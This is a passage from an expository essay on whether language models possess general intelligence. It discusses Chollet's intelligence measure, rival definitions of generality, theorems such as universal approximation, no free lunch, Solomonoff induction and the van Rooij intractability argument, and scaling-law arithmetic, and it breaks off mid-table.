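- **Experience**, E, is the relevant new information in the practice data. Each step adds [H(S | system) − H(S | system, data)] / H(S). A slow learner that needs the same lesson again is charged for it again.
- **Generalisation difficulty** is the share of S still missing from the initial system and T together: G = H(S | T, initial system) / H(S).

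The third quantity is the least familiar, but an example illustrates it. Suppose the correct answer in practice is "false" for −0.75 and "true" for 0.15. The short rule "true if above zero" fits both, but it fails on a test where the correct answer for −0.1 is "true". Chollet infers that a system that always produces the simplest program consistent with its data can't handle such tasks, and he writes that intelligence is not curve-fitting. His inference does not cover every fitted network, because gradient descent does not in general find that program.

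For the final measure, Chollet averages G / (P + E) over a chosen range of tasks, weighting each task by its importance and the level of skill.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, three systems play an unfamiliar card game, and each wins 90% of its test games. The shortest program that plays this well is 1,000 bits long. Systems A and B both start with 200 bits of relevant knowledge, such as the order of the cards. A gets the other 800 bits from 50 practice games. B fails to use most of the information in each game and needs 5,000 games, which offer it 3,800 bits in total. For both, a program just good enough for the practice games would lack 400 of the bits that the test requires. System C plays well because its developers wrote the solution into it.

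| System | Win rate | P | E | G | G / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | 90% | 0.2 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| C | 90% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three systems have the same win rate, but by Chollet's measure A is four times as intelligent as B on this task, and C shows no intelligence. The example is simplified to one task and one course of practice per system, and it gives A and B the same G, although different practice would normally change G. No program can compute H in general, so nobody could measure the bit counts, and in practice the formula is a guide to designing tests.

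System C is why Chollet wants tasks that are new to the developers as well as to the system. In the 1960s, a researcher named Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Chollet objects that Evans had in effect solved the puzzles himself and written his solution as a program. Benchmarks with many tasks have the same defect if developers know the tasks beforehand. Chollet designed his ARC puzzles to avoid this defect.

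How the measure applies to a language model is less clear. If the system under test is the trained model, then anything from pretraining that bears on the task counts towards P, while irrelevant knowledge barely lowers its score. Chollet makes an exception for built-in learning strategies. He counts these as intelligence, so a test should measure them rather than correct for them. This exception matters to proponents of scaling, who say that pretraining produces such strategies. A test that corrected for everything from pretraining would miss them. Chollet concedes that the boundary between knowledge and learning strategies is fluid, because knowledge also makes learning easier.

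His standard is also stricter than the definition of a general learning mechanism, which sets no limit on practice. System B might meet that definition by eventually learning any card game, even if it learns too slowly to meet his standard. Efficiency is still useful evidence, because a system that succeeds after seeing ten examples of a new rule can't have done so by storing a close match for every case.

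### Other standards of generality

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in a *Nature* comment titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, take the view that broad performance is enough to show general intelligence. We credit other people with general intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues think machines deserve the same treatment. No single test is decisive, but evidence accumulates. Erika Johnson, in an account for the University of California, describes their three tiers of evidence: adequate conversation; expert work, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problems in several fields; and revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues judged that leading language models had already reached the first two.

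The philosopher Tim Maudlin disagrees in a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* at Daily Nous. He raises the lookup table and adds that when we draw conclusions from behaviour, we should use everything we know about how it came about. Knowing that a person had no phone during an exam affects what we make of the answers. The size argument rules out a literal table, but his second point stands. No one is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, and probably could have learned something else. A model trained on trillions of words may owe its breadth to the breadth of its training. So breadth is weaker evidence of a learning mechanism in a model than in a person, although the evidence gets stronger as the tasks move away from anything in the training data.

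Chen and colleagues also answer the complaint that models need far more data than children do. They say that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a year. That is true, but we can't infer from their equal skill at chess which of them would learn a new game sooner.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues including Yann LeCun (2026) reject generality as a goal in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that people seem general to themselves only because they can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen is the best human chess player, yet an ordinary computer can beat him easily. They propose judging systems by how quickly they adapt to new tasks, and aiming for systems that can learn to surpass people at anything important. They object to Chollet's definition because he calls human intelligence general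 "only in a limited sense", which they consider a contradiction.

Much of this disagreement is about the word "general". A general learning mechanism has to cover a wide range of tasks, but not every possible one. Carlsen's limits at chess concern how good one function is, not how many a person can acquire. Speed of adaptation is close to what Chollet measures, but it needs a unit, because a system may need few examples to adapt but a lot of computation.

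Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, keep generality and give up intelligence. They define the generality of a model M as its expected performance over tasks t drawn from a distribution Q:

E_G(M) = 𝔼_{t∼Q}[f_M(t)],

where f_M(t) is the model's score on task t, from 0 to 1. This definition doesn't assume that one fixed list of tasks will always be representative, or that a hidden quantity called intelligence explains the scores. They report that models' scores on ARC puzzles often fail to match people's preferences among the same models. They also treat generality as multitask learning, in which a system learns what many tasks have in common, and argue that testing on more tasks gives a firmer guarantee about further tasks from the same source.

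The definition is clear and practical, but it doesn't by itself distinguish a general mechanism from many fitted functions. A system with one fitted function for each of a thousand tasks gets a perfect score if Q contains only those tasks. If Q also includes tasks that nobody prepared for, a high score is evidence of a general mechanism.

These standards are harder to apply if a system's abilities are very uneven. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI systems to combine superhuman insight with errors that few people would make, sometimes in the same field. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and they see no unique way to weigh possible goals and environments against one another. One absurd mistake therefore doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, any more than optical illusions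 show that people lack it. A high IQ test score also doesn't show that a machine has the other abilities that tend to go with such a score in people.

This is a good reason not to rely on single errors, but a pattern of errors can still be informative. ChatGPT's mistake about steel and feathers was the right answer to a more familiar question. If a system's errors usually take that form, and become more common as tasks become less familiar, stored functions are the better explanation. Errors unrelated to familiarity would be much less informative.

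### Fixing the test in advance

People can choose a standard of success after the fact, just as they can choose a reward. Supporters can pick out whatever a model did well, and critics can decide after each success that the task never required intelligence. Chollet quotes the writer Pamela McCorduck, who complained that whenever a program did something impressive, critics replied "that's not thinking". He defends the critics on chess, arguing that the intelligence lay with the researchers who built the program. But unless critics say beforehand what would change their minds, no result can count against their view.

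Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of passing any one test. If its developers run 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A report that mentions only the pass would be accurate but misleading.

Examiners should therefore decide before they see any results how they will select tasks, what score counts as a pass, how many attempts the system gets, and what help it may have. They should keep the tasks secret and replace them after use, because developers can train on any task they have seen.

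What a test measures depends partly on how much help the system is allowed. Barack and Jaegle (2022) argue in *Extended Intelligence* that success belongs to an agent together with its context. They compare this to a battery, a wire and a socket, which can light a bulb only when connected in a circuit. A language model may likewise depend on its harness, the software that feeds it inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions. A harness that stays the same for every task can reasonably be counted as part of the mechanism, but if people rebuild it for each task, they are doing some of the work that a general mechanism is supposed to do.

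Even a well-designed test provides only limited evidence. Suppose a system with a general mechanism would pass a test 80% of the time, and a system with only many fitted functions would pass it 40% of the time. A pass then doubles the odds in favour of a general mechanism. A failure cuts them to a third, because the failure rates are 20% and 60%. From even odds, the probability of a general mechanism would rise to 67% after a pass or fall to 25% after a failure. Five passes in a row would bring the odds to 32 to 1, but only if the tests were independent, and a single leak of the tasks could invalidate all five. A test that both kinds of system pass equally often, such as a chess match after unlimited practice, does not change the odds.

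### What each explanation predicts

Five kinds of observation could distinguish a general mechanism from many fitted functions. One is the choice of representation, or how a solver describes a problem. In the domino puzzle, for example, the solver has to start thinking about the colours of the squares. Each observation has a main confound, something else that could produce the same result.

| Observation | Many fitted functions | General mechanism | Main confound |
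|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen tasks | Scores fall as tasks become less like the training data | Scores hold up across many kinds of new task, perhaps after practice | The tasks resemble training data in ways nobody noticed |
| Sample efficiency | A few examples are enough only when they point to a familiar rule | A few examples can be enough for a new rule, and more examples help | Pretraining already supplied most of the rule |
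| Self-chosen representations | The system succeeds when people put the problem in a suitable form | The system finds a suitable form itself | The training text contained the reformulation, or a prompt hinted at it |
| Lasting learning | Skills stay the same until developers retrain the system | Experience on one task improves later work, and old skills survive | The harness stores the lessons, or people select them |
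| Internal mechanism | Different tasks use largely separate parts of the network | Shared parts turn examples into new rules, and disabling them harms learning on many tasks | The shared parts only retrieve stored rules |

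## What mathematical theorems do and do not settle

Test results can make it more or less likely that a system uses a general mechanism rather than many fitted functions, but they can't prove it. A proof would be more decisive, and people on both sides have cited theorems as though they settled the question. Enthusiasts point out that neural networks can approximate any continuous function. Sceptics answer that no learning algorithm beats the others across all possible tasks, or that learning to behave like a person from data would take astronomically long. The theorems are sound, but their relevance to the dispute depends on their assumptions.

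### Universal approximation

In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, published proofs that neural networks are universal approximators. For any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs, and any tolerance, however small, some network with a single hidden layer (one layer of units between input and output) stays within that tolerance of the function's value for every input in the range. The theorem sets no limit on how many hidden units the network may need.

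With one input, the construction is simple. Sutherland (2025), in *Universal Approximation*, a set of lecture notes, uses units that output 0 below a threshold and 1 from the threshold upwards. The network multiplies each unit's output by a weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = a₁·1(x ≥ b₁) + a₂·1(x ≥ b₂) + …

Here 1(x ≥ b) equals 1 when x is at least b, and 0 otherwise. The falling stone that least squares failed to fit drops 4.9t² metres in t seconds. To approximate its distance to within a metre over the first three seconds, we set every weight to 1 and put the first threshold at 0.45 seconds, when the stone has fallen one metre, the second at 0.64 seconds, when it has fallen two, and so on up to the 44th, just before three seconds. The output is then the true distance rounded down to a whole metre. An accuracy of one centimetre would take about 4,400 units.

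Sutherland's general recipe spaces the thresholds evenly. If the slope never exceeds M on the interval from 0 to 1, meeting a tolerance of ε takes M/ε units, rounded up. The stone would need 89 units instead of 44, because the recipe uses the spacing required by the steepest stretch across the whole interval.

Most real networks use smoother units, but *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* shows, in the chapter *A visual proof that neural nets can compute any function*, that an S-shaped unit becomes almost a step when its input weight is very large. The book compares the finished network to a lookup table, and the stone network has the same weaknesses as a table. At four seconds the stone has fallen 78.4 metres but the output is still 44, an error the theorem doesn't rule out because it covers only the chosen range. We also needed the formula to place the thresholds, so the construction involved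 no learning from data.

With more inputs, the same approach needs a grid. If we cut each input's range into ten slices, each added input multiplies the number of cells by ten.

| Inputs | Cells to fill |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,000 |
| 12 | 1 trillion |
| 784 (the pixels of one MNIST digit) | 10⁷⁸⁴ |

With 12 inputs, there are already more cells than weights in the largest K2-Horizon model. Dividing the brightness range of each of the 784 pixels into only two slices, dark and light, still gives about 10²³⁶ cells. Sutherland notes that a cleverer construction would not avoid this exponential growth, because approximating *arbitrary* continuous functions requires it.

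The functions people care about may need far smaller networks. Sutherland's notes also include the result that if a program can compute a yes-or-no function of some bits in at most T steps, a network whose size grows only as T² can compute it too. A function with a fast program therefore doesn't need an enormous table.

None of this shows that training will find the right network. Finding the best weights is NP-hard in general, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for many scheduling, routing and logic problems for which none is known. Sutherland points out that this holds even for a single unit of a common type with squared loss. Gradient descent often does well anyway, and the approximation theorem does not explain why.

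Polynomials and decision trees are universal too, as Karl Weierstrass proved for polynomials in the nineteenth century. Sutherland gives the example of a function that predicts how a very smart person would respond to any text of up to 128,000 bytes. Some neural network approximates this function, and so does some gigantic decision tree. The fourth-degree polynomial that passed through all five rounded thermometer readings also came from a universal family, yet its prediction at the boiling point of water was off by 79 degrees.

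The theorem does help proponents by showing that a network with fixed weights can approximate a learning procedure. Least squares on five pairs, for example, is a continuous function of the pairs and the new input, provided the five inputs are not all close to the same value, so some network approximates it as closely as we like. Critics therefore can't argue that networks are the wrong kind of object to contain a procedure B, though they can still argue that training will not produce one.

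Universality also limits what can be guaranteed about learning. Learning theorists often use a standard called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. A learner meets it if some number of examples, fixed in advance, is enough to bring it close to the best function in a family with high probability. Hirahara and Nanashima stress in *On Worst-Case Learning in Relativized Heuristica* that the learner must do this for every function in the family and every distribution of examples. Sutherland shows that no learner can meet this standard for a universal family of yes-or-no classifiers. Such a family can match any labels on any finite set of points, so a perfect match on the points already seen doesn't constrain the labels on the rest. A learner can still make progress by trying simple functions before complicated ones, but it then relies on that preference as well as the data.

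### No free lunch

David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem shows that all learning algorithms do equally well on inputs outside the training data when their errors are averaged over all possible target functions with equal weight. How well an algorithm does on a particular target function therefore depends on whether its preferences for some functions over others suit that target.

A small example shows why. An examiner has labelled each of the numbers 1 to 5 "yes" or "no" and reveals that the first three labels are yes, no, yes. One learner expects the alternation to continue, so it guesses "no" for 4 and "yes" for 5. Another guesses the opposite for each number, and a third always guesses "yes". The table gives the number of correct guesses each learner makes under each possible labelling of 4 and 5.

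| True labels of 4 and 5 | Alternation (no, yes) | Opposite (yes, no) | Always yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| yes, no | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| no, yes | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| no, no | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | **1** | **1** | **1** |

Whatever label a learner guesses for an unseen number, the guess is correct under half of the labellings. The revealed labels don't improve the guess, because every way of labelling the remaining numbers is equally common.

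In a podcast interview that Steven Byrnes quotes at length in *Response to Blake Richards*, the neuroscientist Blake Richards used the theorem to argue against the idea of artificial general intelligence. He argued that mathematics rules it out if "general" means good at literally anything. But he added that the theorem covers all possible tasks, including bizarre ones that nobody wants done, and that there is no such proof for the tasks people care about. People who cite the theorem often omit this caveat.

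That caveat removes most of the theorem's force, because nearly all of the labellings in the average have no pattern. For 100 unseen numbers, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible labellings but fewer than 2⁹⁰ programs shorter than 90 bits, so fewer than one labelling in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the 100-bit list of labels. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023), Micah Goldblum and colleagues argued that real data come disproportionately from this compressible minority, and that neural networks are also biased toward simple patterns. They found that networks designed for images could compress data from unrelated fields, and that even untrained language models with random weights tended to produce simple sequences.

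The theorem applies to people too. Averaged over all possible labellings, a physicist's predictions are no more accurate than chance. So if the theorem showed that machines can't have general intelligence, it would show the same about people.

Richards still doubted that one system could fold proteins, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and chat about someone's grandmother. Byrnes replies that these are the wrong tasks to list. Skill at folding proteins has little to do with skill at directing traffic, but *building* a system that folds proteins has a lot in common with building one that directs traffic. Byrnes imagines giving the young John von Neumann, the mathematician and computing pioneer, a research library, a computing cluster and 30 years to work on each such problem. Byrnes also uses "general" in the sense of "in general, Boston has nice weather", which allows exceptions.

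In the terms used for the temperature formula, Richards describes the limits of a single f, while Byrnes describes a B, a procedure that builds specialised functions. Such a procedure need not perform every task itself, so the reply counters the appeal to no free lunch, but it doesn't show how to obtain the procedure.

The theorem does rule out a learner that needs no assumptions. Every successful learner has an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some functions over others that fit the same data. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, gives the example of convolutional networks, whose structure suits natural images. Guerzhoy adds that whether any automatic induction succeeds depends on how our universe happens to be, so arguing that it must fail here requires evidence about the universe as well as mathematics.

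This partly supports Roitblat's account of what people contribute, since the preferences must have a source. Meta-learning can supply new ones. For example, training on thousands of invented temperature scales biases a network toward straight lines. But the outer training procedure needs its own preferences to produce that bias.

### Universal machines and universal induction

A different objection is that a function with frozen weights must be limited to whatever its designers put in. Alan Turing's work of 1936 contains a counterexample. Turing described a universal machine U, a single fixed machine that takes a program p and an input x and produces whatever p would produce from x:

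U(p, x) = p(x)

Every modern interpreter can perform a far wider range of tasks than its developers listed, because its input carries the instructions. The software that runs Python programs, for example, doesn't change when a user types in a new program, yet it can run a temperature conversion, a chess engine or least squares.

An interpreter cannot learn on its own, because somebody has to write the program p. Ray Solomonoff removed that requirement in the 1960s with a rule for predicting the next bit of any sequence. The rule takes every program that would print the sequence so far and gives a program of length L bits a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. It then predicts the next bit by a weighted vote among these programs.

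Suppose the sequence so far is 010101 and only three programs match it, with lengths invented for this example. The first repeats 01 forever and is 8 bits long. The other two are each 14 bits long. One prints 010101 and then only ones, and the other prints 010101 and then only zeros. The three programs' weights are in the ratio 64:1:1. The first program and the one that continues with zeros both predict 0 next, so the rule gives 0 a probability of 65/66, or about 98%.

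If the shortest program that prints the whole sequence is K bits long, the rule favours the wrong bit at most K times. That program always matches the bits seen so far, so the total weight M of all matching programs never falls below 2⁻ᴷ. M starts at no more than 1 and at least halves with each mistake, so there can be at most K mistakes. For a sequence with a 200-bit program, the rule makes at most 200 mistakes, even if the sequence is infinite, and it requires no information about what kind of pattern to expect.

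Solomonoff induction is a fixed rule. Only its input sequence changes as it learns, which is also true of a language model learning in context. Solomonoff induction therefore shows that a fixed function can, in principle, be a general learner.

No computer can carry out this method exactly, because that would require knowing which programs will eventually print something, and Turing proved that no program can decide this in every case. Approximations also take a lot of computation, since there are 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, programs of 200 bits. The method also has an inductive bias towards programs that are short in the language of the chosen machine, so it does no better than guessing on Wolpert's average.

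The relevant question is how much of this ability remains with limited computation. Hirahara and Nanashima prove that an efficient counterpart of universal induction is feasible if the problems in NP (those whose solutions are quick to check) are easy on average. This is a strong assumption, because modern cryptography would fail if it were true. They also construct, without any unproven assumption, an efficient method that does as well as any other efficient method. This falls far short of learning every computable pattern, but researchers have trained neural networks to approximate universal prediction on a small scale.

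### What transformers can compute

Almost all language models are transformers, networks that process their input tokens in parallel through a fixed number of layers. Whether a transformer could act as an interpreter depends on how it produces its answer.

Older results show that networks can compute a great deal, but only under idealised assumptions. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in the 1990s that a recurrent network, which feeds its own state back into itself, can simulate any Turing machine if its numbers have unlimited precision, which real hardware lacks because it rounds numbers.

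William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal studied a more realistic case, in which the transformer's numerical precision grows only slowly with the length of the input. They proved that if such a transformer must answer immediately, it can compute only what circuits of fixed depth can compute. These circuits may be wide, but they can't get deeper as the input gets longer. Complexity theorists widely believe that this limit rules out some simple step-by-step tasks.

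One such task is to track the order of five cups in a row, labelled A to E, through a long list of swaps. After swapping positions 1 and 3 the order is C B A D E, and after then swapping positions 2 and 3 it is C A B D E. A person can follow any number of swaps by updating the order each time. If the widespread belief about circuits is right, no transformer that answers immediately can do this for lists of every length. A large one may still handle quite long lists, because the theorem concerns lists whose length grows without limit.

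The limit changes if the model can write before it answers. It can then record the new order after each swap and read it back for the next step, so the number of layers no longer determines the number of steps in the calculation. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that the gain depends on how much the model writes.

| Written steps for an input of length n | What some transformer can do |
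|---|---|
| None | Only what fixed-depth circuits can do |
| About n | Track any system with a fixed, finite set of states, such as the cups |
| Any polynomial number, such as n² or n³ | Solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The last two rows assume a slightly modified version of the standard transformer. Their results apply broadly because running a given program for a polynomial number of steps is itself a polynomial-time problem. So some transformer with frozen weights can read a description of least squares, or of gradient descent for a small network, and carry it out on data in its input. The same weights can compute much more in a loop than in a single pass, which gives some support to Chollet's decision to treat test-time adaptation separately from stored skill.

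These theorems again show only that certain weights exist, and training might never reach them. A real model has limited room for written steps, although any physical computer has limited memory too. Whether extra written steps also let a model form new concepts is a separate dispute.

### A claimed proof that learning is intractable

The most ambitious sceptical theorem concerns whether learning can find the right weights. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that human thought may be a kind of computation and that some program could therefore reproduce it. But they argue that learning such a program from human behaviour is intractable, meaning that the computation required grows so fast with the size of the problem that nobody could ever complete it.

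They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The data are pairs (s, b), each giving a situation and something a person might do in it, drawn from a distribution D. A situation is a string of up to n bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains the ones that are human-like in situation s. The engineer must find a program of at most K bits for an algorithm A that satisfies

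Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random choice. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours would be human-like, the rate is 1%. The margin ε(n) can be very small, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than every fraction of the form 1/nᵈ. With ε(n) = 1/n² and situations of 1,000 bits, beating chance by one in a million would be enough. The engineer also needs only a small probability of finding such a program. These weak requirements make the theorem stronger, because an engineer who can't meet them can't meet stricter ones either.

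The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver can draw examples (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. It knows that one of two things is true and must tell which: either some efficient program of at most k bits always predicts y correctly, or no program of that size does more than negligibly better than a coin toss. The complexity theorist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable. The rest of the argument is by contradiction.

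1. Suppose a fast learning method could solve Dr. Ingenia's problem.
2. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh examples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, a perfect program must exist. If it doesn't, then very probably none does.

The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara's theorem rules out. So no such method exists.

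Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI built in the near future is at best a "decoy" that resembles a mind only until someone tests it carefully. They extend the conclusion to single capacities, such as language and perception, and say that building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help because assembling the pieces would also be intractable.

Guerzhoy objects to the second step, where D is no longer the distribution of human behaviour but can be any distribution from which an efficient program could draw examples. A method that learns from human data might fail completely on the artificial examples in Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case the contradiction does not arise. The theorem shows that no fast method can learn from *every* such distribution, which leaves open whether one can learn from the distribution of human behaviour.

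Guerzhoy illustrates the problem by applying the same proof to image recognition. Nothing in the mathematics describes human behaviour, so replacing "human-like AI" with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, would "prove" that learning to classify those photographs is intractable. Yet networks learned to do it in 2012. The argument would also apply to telling bright images from dark ones by their average brightness, which is trivial.

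The objection succeeds against the headline claim. Van Rooij and colleagues present the difficulty of their idealised problem as a lower bound on that of the real one. Perfect data make the idealised problem easier, but the requirement to cope with any distribution makes it much harder. The theorem holds for the general problem, but researchers have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 that some functions are easy to compute and hard to learn from examples.

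Restricting the data can make functions much easier to learn. Blanc, Koch and colleagues describe a family of functions that requires exponentially many examples under the usual PAC standard, but is learnable in polynomial time if the examples come from a distribution that an efficient process could sample. The van Rooij theorem already includes a restriction of this kind, so their result does not refute it. But human behaviour has much more structure than this restriction requires. For example, recorded chess moves nearly always obey the rules of chess.

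A defender of the intractability proof could say that people can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour must contain the hard cases. Guerzhoy replies that working memory is small and people need pen and paper for long calculations. If the data include what they write down, learning may become much easier. If the data omit these notes, the problem may be hard for an uninteresting reason, as when someone encrypts messages with a key that the learner never sees. A repaired proof would need to define human-like behaviour precisely and allow for learners with suitable inductive biases. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that learning from human data is intractable, not that it is tractable.

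The exchange has continued, but the proof has not been repaired. Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original article. The same year, *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* again treated the intractability result as established.

In the workshop paper *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) also questions an assumption behind such results. The results require at least P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. Nobody had proved it when the blog Computational Complexity (2026) discussed the question in June. Guerzhoy argues that anyone who thinks physical processes produced human language should hesitate to accept these results, because if producing speakers is intractable, then either P equals NP or something exponentially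 unlikely happened on Earth.

The dilemma is weaker than it looks. Intractability describes how the required computation grows over an infinite family of problems, while the evolution of one species is a single case, which may have been an easy one. Evolution also didn't learn by sampling recorded human behaviour. But the point about growth also weakens the original argument. Engineers need a method that works at human scale, not for situations of unlimited length, and a theorem about growth doesn't establish how much computation that takes.

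Van Rooij and colleagues make a stronger case against the narrower claim that general AI is inevitable. They are right that guaranteeing general AI would require a feasible procedure that provably finds it, and nobody has one. Guerzhoy agrees that no such proof exists.

### The strong claims that fail

The theorems rule out strong claims on both sides. Critics can't claim that a system with fixed weights is unable, even in principle, to learn generally, since Solomonoff's rule is fixed and learns every computable pattern. Enthusiasts can't infer success from universal approximation, since it also applies to a giant decision tree. They also can't expect a learner to do without inductive bias or, if a widely held conjecture is true, expect an efficient learner to handle every distribution that an efficient program can generate.

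Guerzhoy's 2026 paper sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of limit they invoke. Human-level language might be impossible to compute, require too much computation, be beyond what the network can represent, be impossible to learn from a feasible amount of data, or not be a computation at all. Some arguments belong in a different category than they first appear to. The phrase "stochastic parrots", for instance, suggests that language models resemble older programs that predicted each word from the few before it. Such a program can't add two numbers of arbitrary length, but a transformer that writes out its steps can represent the addition method taught in schools. Guerzhoy therefore reads this objection as one about learning. He reads Yann LeCun's complaint that language models lack a model of the world the same way, because a large enough network could represent such a model.

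Many of the arguments are about learnability. They depend on which procedures gradient descent finds with the text, rewards and computing power available to developers, and none of these theorems settles that.

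## The scaling reply and what falling prediction error shows

The theorems leave open whether gradient descent will find procedures for learning. Proponents of scaling expect that it will if the network is large enough and the text varied enough. This expectation is central to the scaling hypothesis, the claim that larger models, more data and more computation will produce general abilities without a fundamentally new mechanism.

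Part of the case for scaling is historical. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton, one of the four researchers who proposed the reward-is-enough hypothesis, reviewed seventy years of AI research. He found that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, programs built on human knowledge of the task did well at first, then lost to general methods of search and learning that could use more computation. The pattern is suggestive, but it doesn't explain why a program that predicts text should learn to do anything else.

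### Why prediction might produce a learner

Nobody had designed OpenAI's GPT-3 to pick up new tasks from a few examples. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), written after the model's release, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argued that this ability came from the model's size and its training text.

1. People use grammar, arithmetic and knowledge of the world when they write. A model that predicts their text very well therefore needs some equivalent of those skills.
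2. Training picks up the easy regularities first. Letter frequencies and spaces cut the error from 8 bits per character to about 5, and spelling cuts it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, sentences start to make sense. People achieve roughly 0.7 bits, and much of the remaining gap lies in passages that require reasoning or keeping track of facts.
3. Storing cases separately gets expensive as the data grow, whereas one procedure for addition covers every sum.
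4. The same is true of learning. A great many passages set up a small task and then continue it, as a quiz or a table in an unfamiliar format does. A procedure that works out the pattern from the first part of a passage will predict the rest better than a separate trick for each kind of passage.
5. Gradient descent favours whatever lowers the error, so in a large enough network it will eventually favour such procedures.

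Scale matters because shortcuts take less space than a general procedure when there are few examples to learn. Branwen guesses that a network could store tens of thousands of sums in the space it needs for a general addition procedure. If so, memorising the 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers would take less space than the procedure, but memorising the 810,000 sums of two three-digit numbers would take more. Branwen also cites video-game experiments in which programs trained on hundreds of levels learned each level individually and got worse at others. Programs trained on thousands of levels began to handle levels they had never seen.

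GPT-3's arithmetic fits the third step. Brown and colleagues found that the full model, with 175 billion weights, answered every two-digit addition problem correctly after a few examples and about 80% of the three-digit ones. The next largest version, with 13 billion weights, got two-digit problems right only about half the time. They also searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found 17. This is good evidence against simple memorising, although their search covered only a couple of ways of writing a sum. It is weaker evidence for the fourth step, because addition is a familiar procedure and the training text contains many explanations of it.

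Branwen had long found the argument unconvincing and compared it to a magic trick. A perfect predictor would have to understand what it reads, but that doesn't show that training will get anywhere near perfection. The world might contain too little text, or the network might use up its capacity on trivia. GPT-3's performance changed Branwen's mind more than the reasoning did.

The last step of the argument seems the weakest. Training reinforces a learning procedure only if it lowers prediction error on text that people have written. Tasks unlike anything in that text don't affect the error, so training doesn't directly improve the model's handling of them. The argument therefore works only if a procedure useful for many tasks in the text also works on tasks unlike them.

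### What ten times the computation buys

The part of the case that researchers can measure most precisely is the loss itself. Across a wide range of sizes, it falls with computation along a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the loss by the same factor. For the GPT-3 family, Brown and colleagues fitted

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048),

where L is the loss per token and C is the training computation in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second, kept up for a day. GPT-3 used about 3,640 of them, so the formula gives it a loss of 2.57 × 3,640^(−0.048), or 1.73. Ten times as much computation multiplies this by 10^(−0.048), which is 0.895, for a loss of 1.55.

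Converted back from logarithms, these losses correspond to the following typical probabilities (strictly, geometric means).

| Computation | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.73 | 18% |
| 10 times as much | 1.55 | 21% |
| 1,000 times as much | 1.24 | 29% |

Halving the loss would take about 1.9 million times as much computation. The formula must also fail eventually, because the loss it gives falls towards zero, while text is partly unpredictable. No amount of training will reveal which name a novelist is about to invent, for example. Later versions of the formula add a constant for this unpredictable part.

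These gains look poor for the money. Whether they are depends on which tokens the model gets better at predicting.

### From a smooth curve to a particular ability

The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy. Branwen gives the example of a sentence in which a woman named Janelle ate some ice cream "because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that guesses at random between "he" and "she" loses one bit on that choice. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, this adds only 0.014 bits per character, though any reader would notice a wrong pronoun.

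Rarer skills affect the average loss even less. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and acquiring it raises the probability of the correct token from one half to nearly one. The average loss then falls by 0.69/10,000, or about 0.00007. The tenfold increase in computation lowered the loss by 0.18, which about 2,600 such skills could account for. The curve doesn't show which skills the model has acquired, and two models with the same loss could have acquired different ones.

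Some abilities also seem to appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. One cause is the way researchers score them. If an answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Each token correct | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
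| 99% | 90% |

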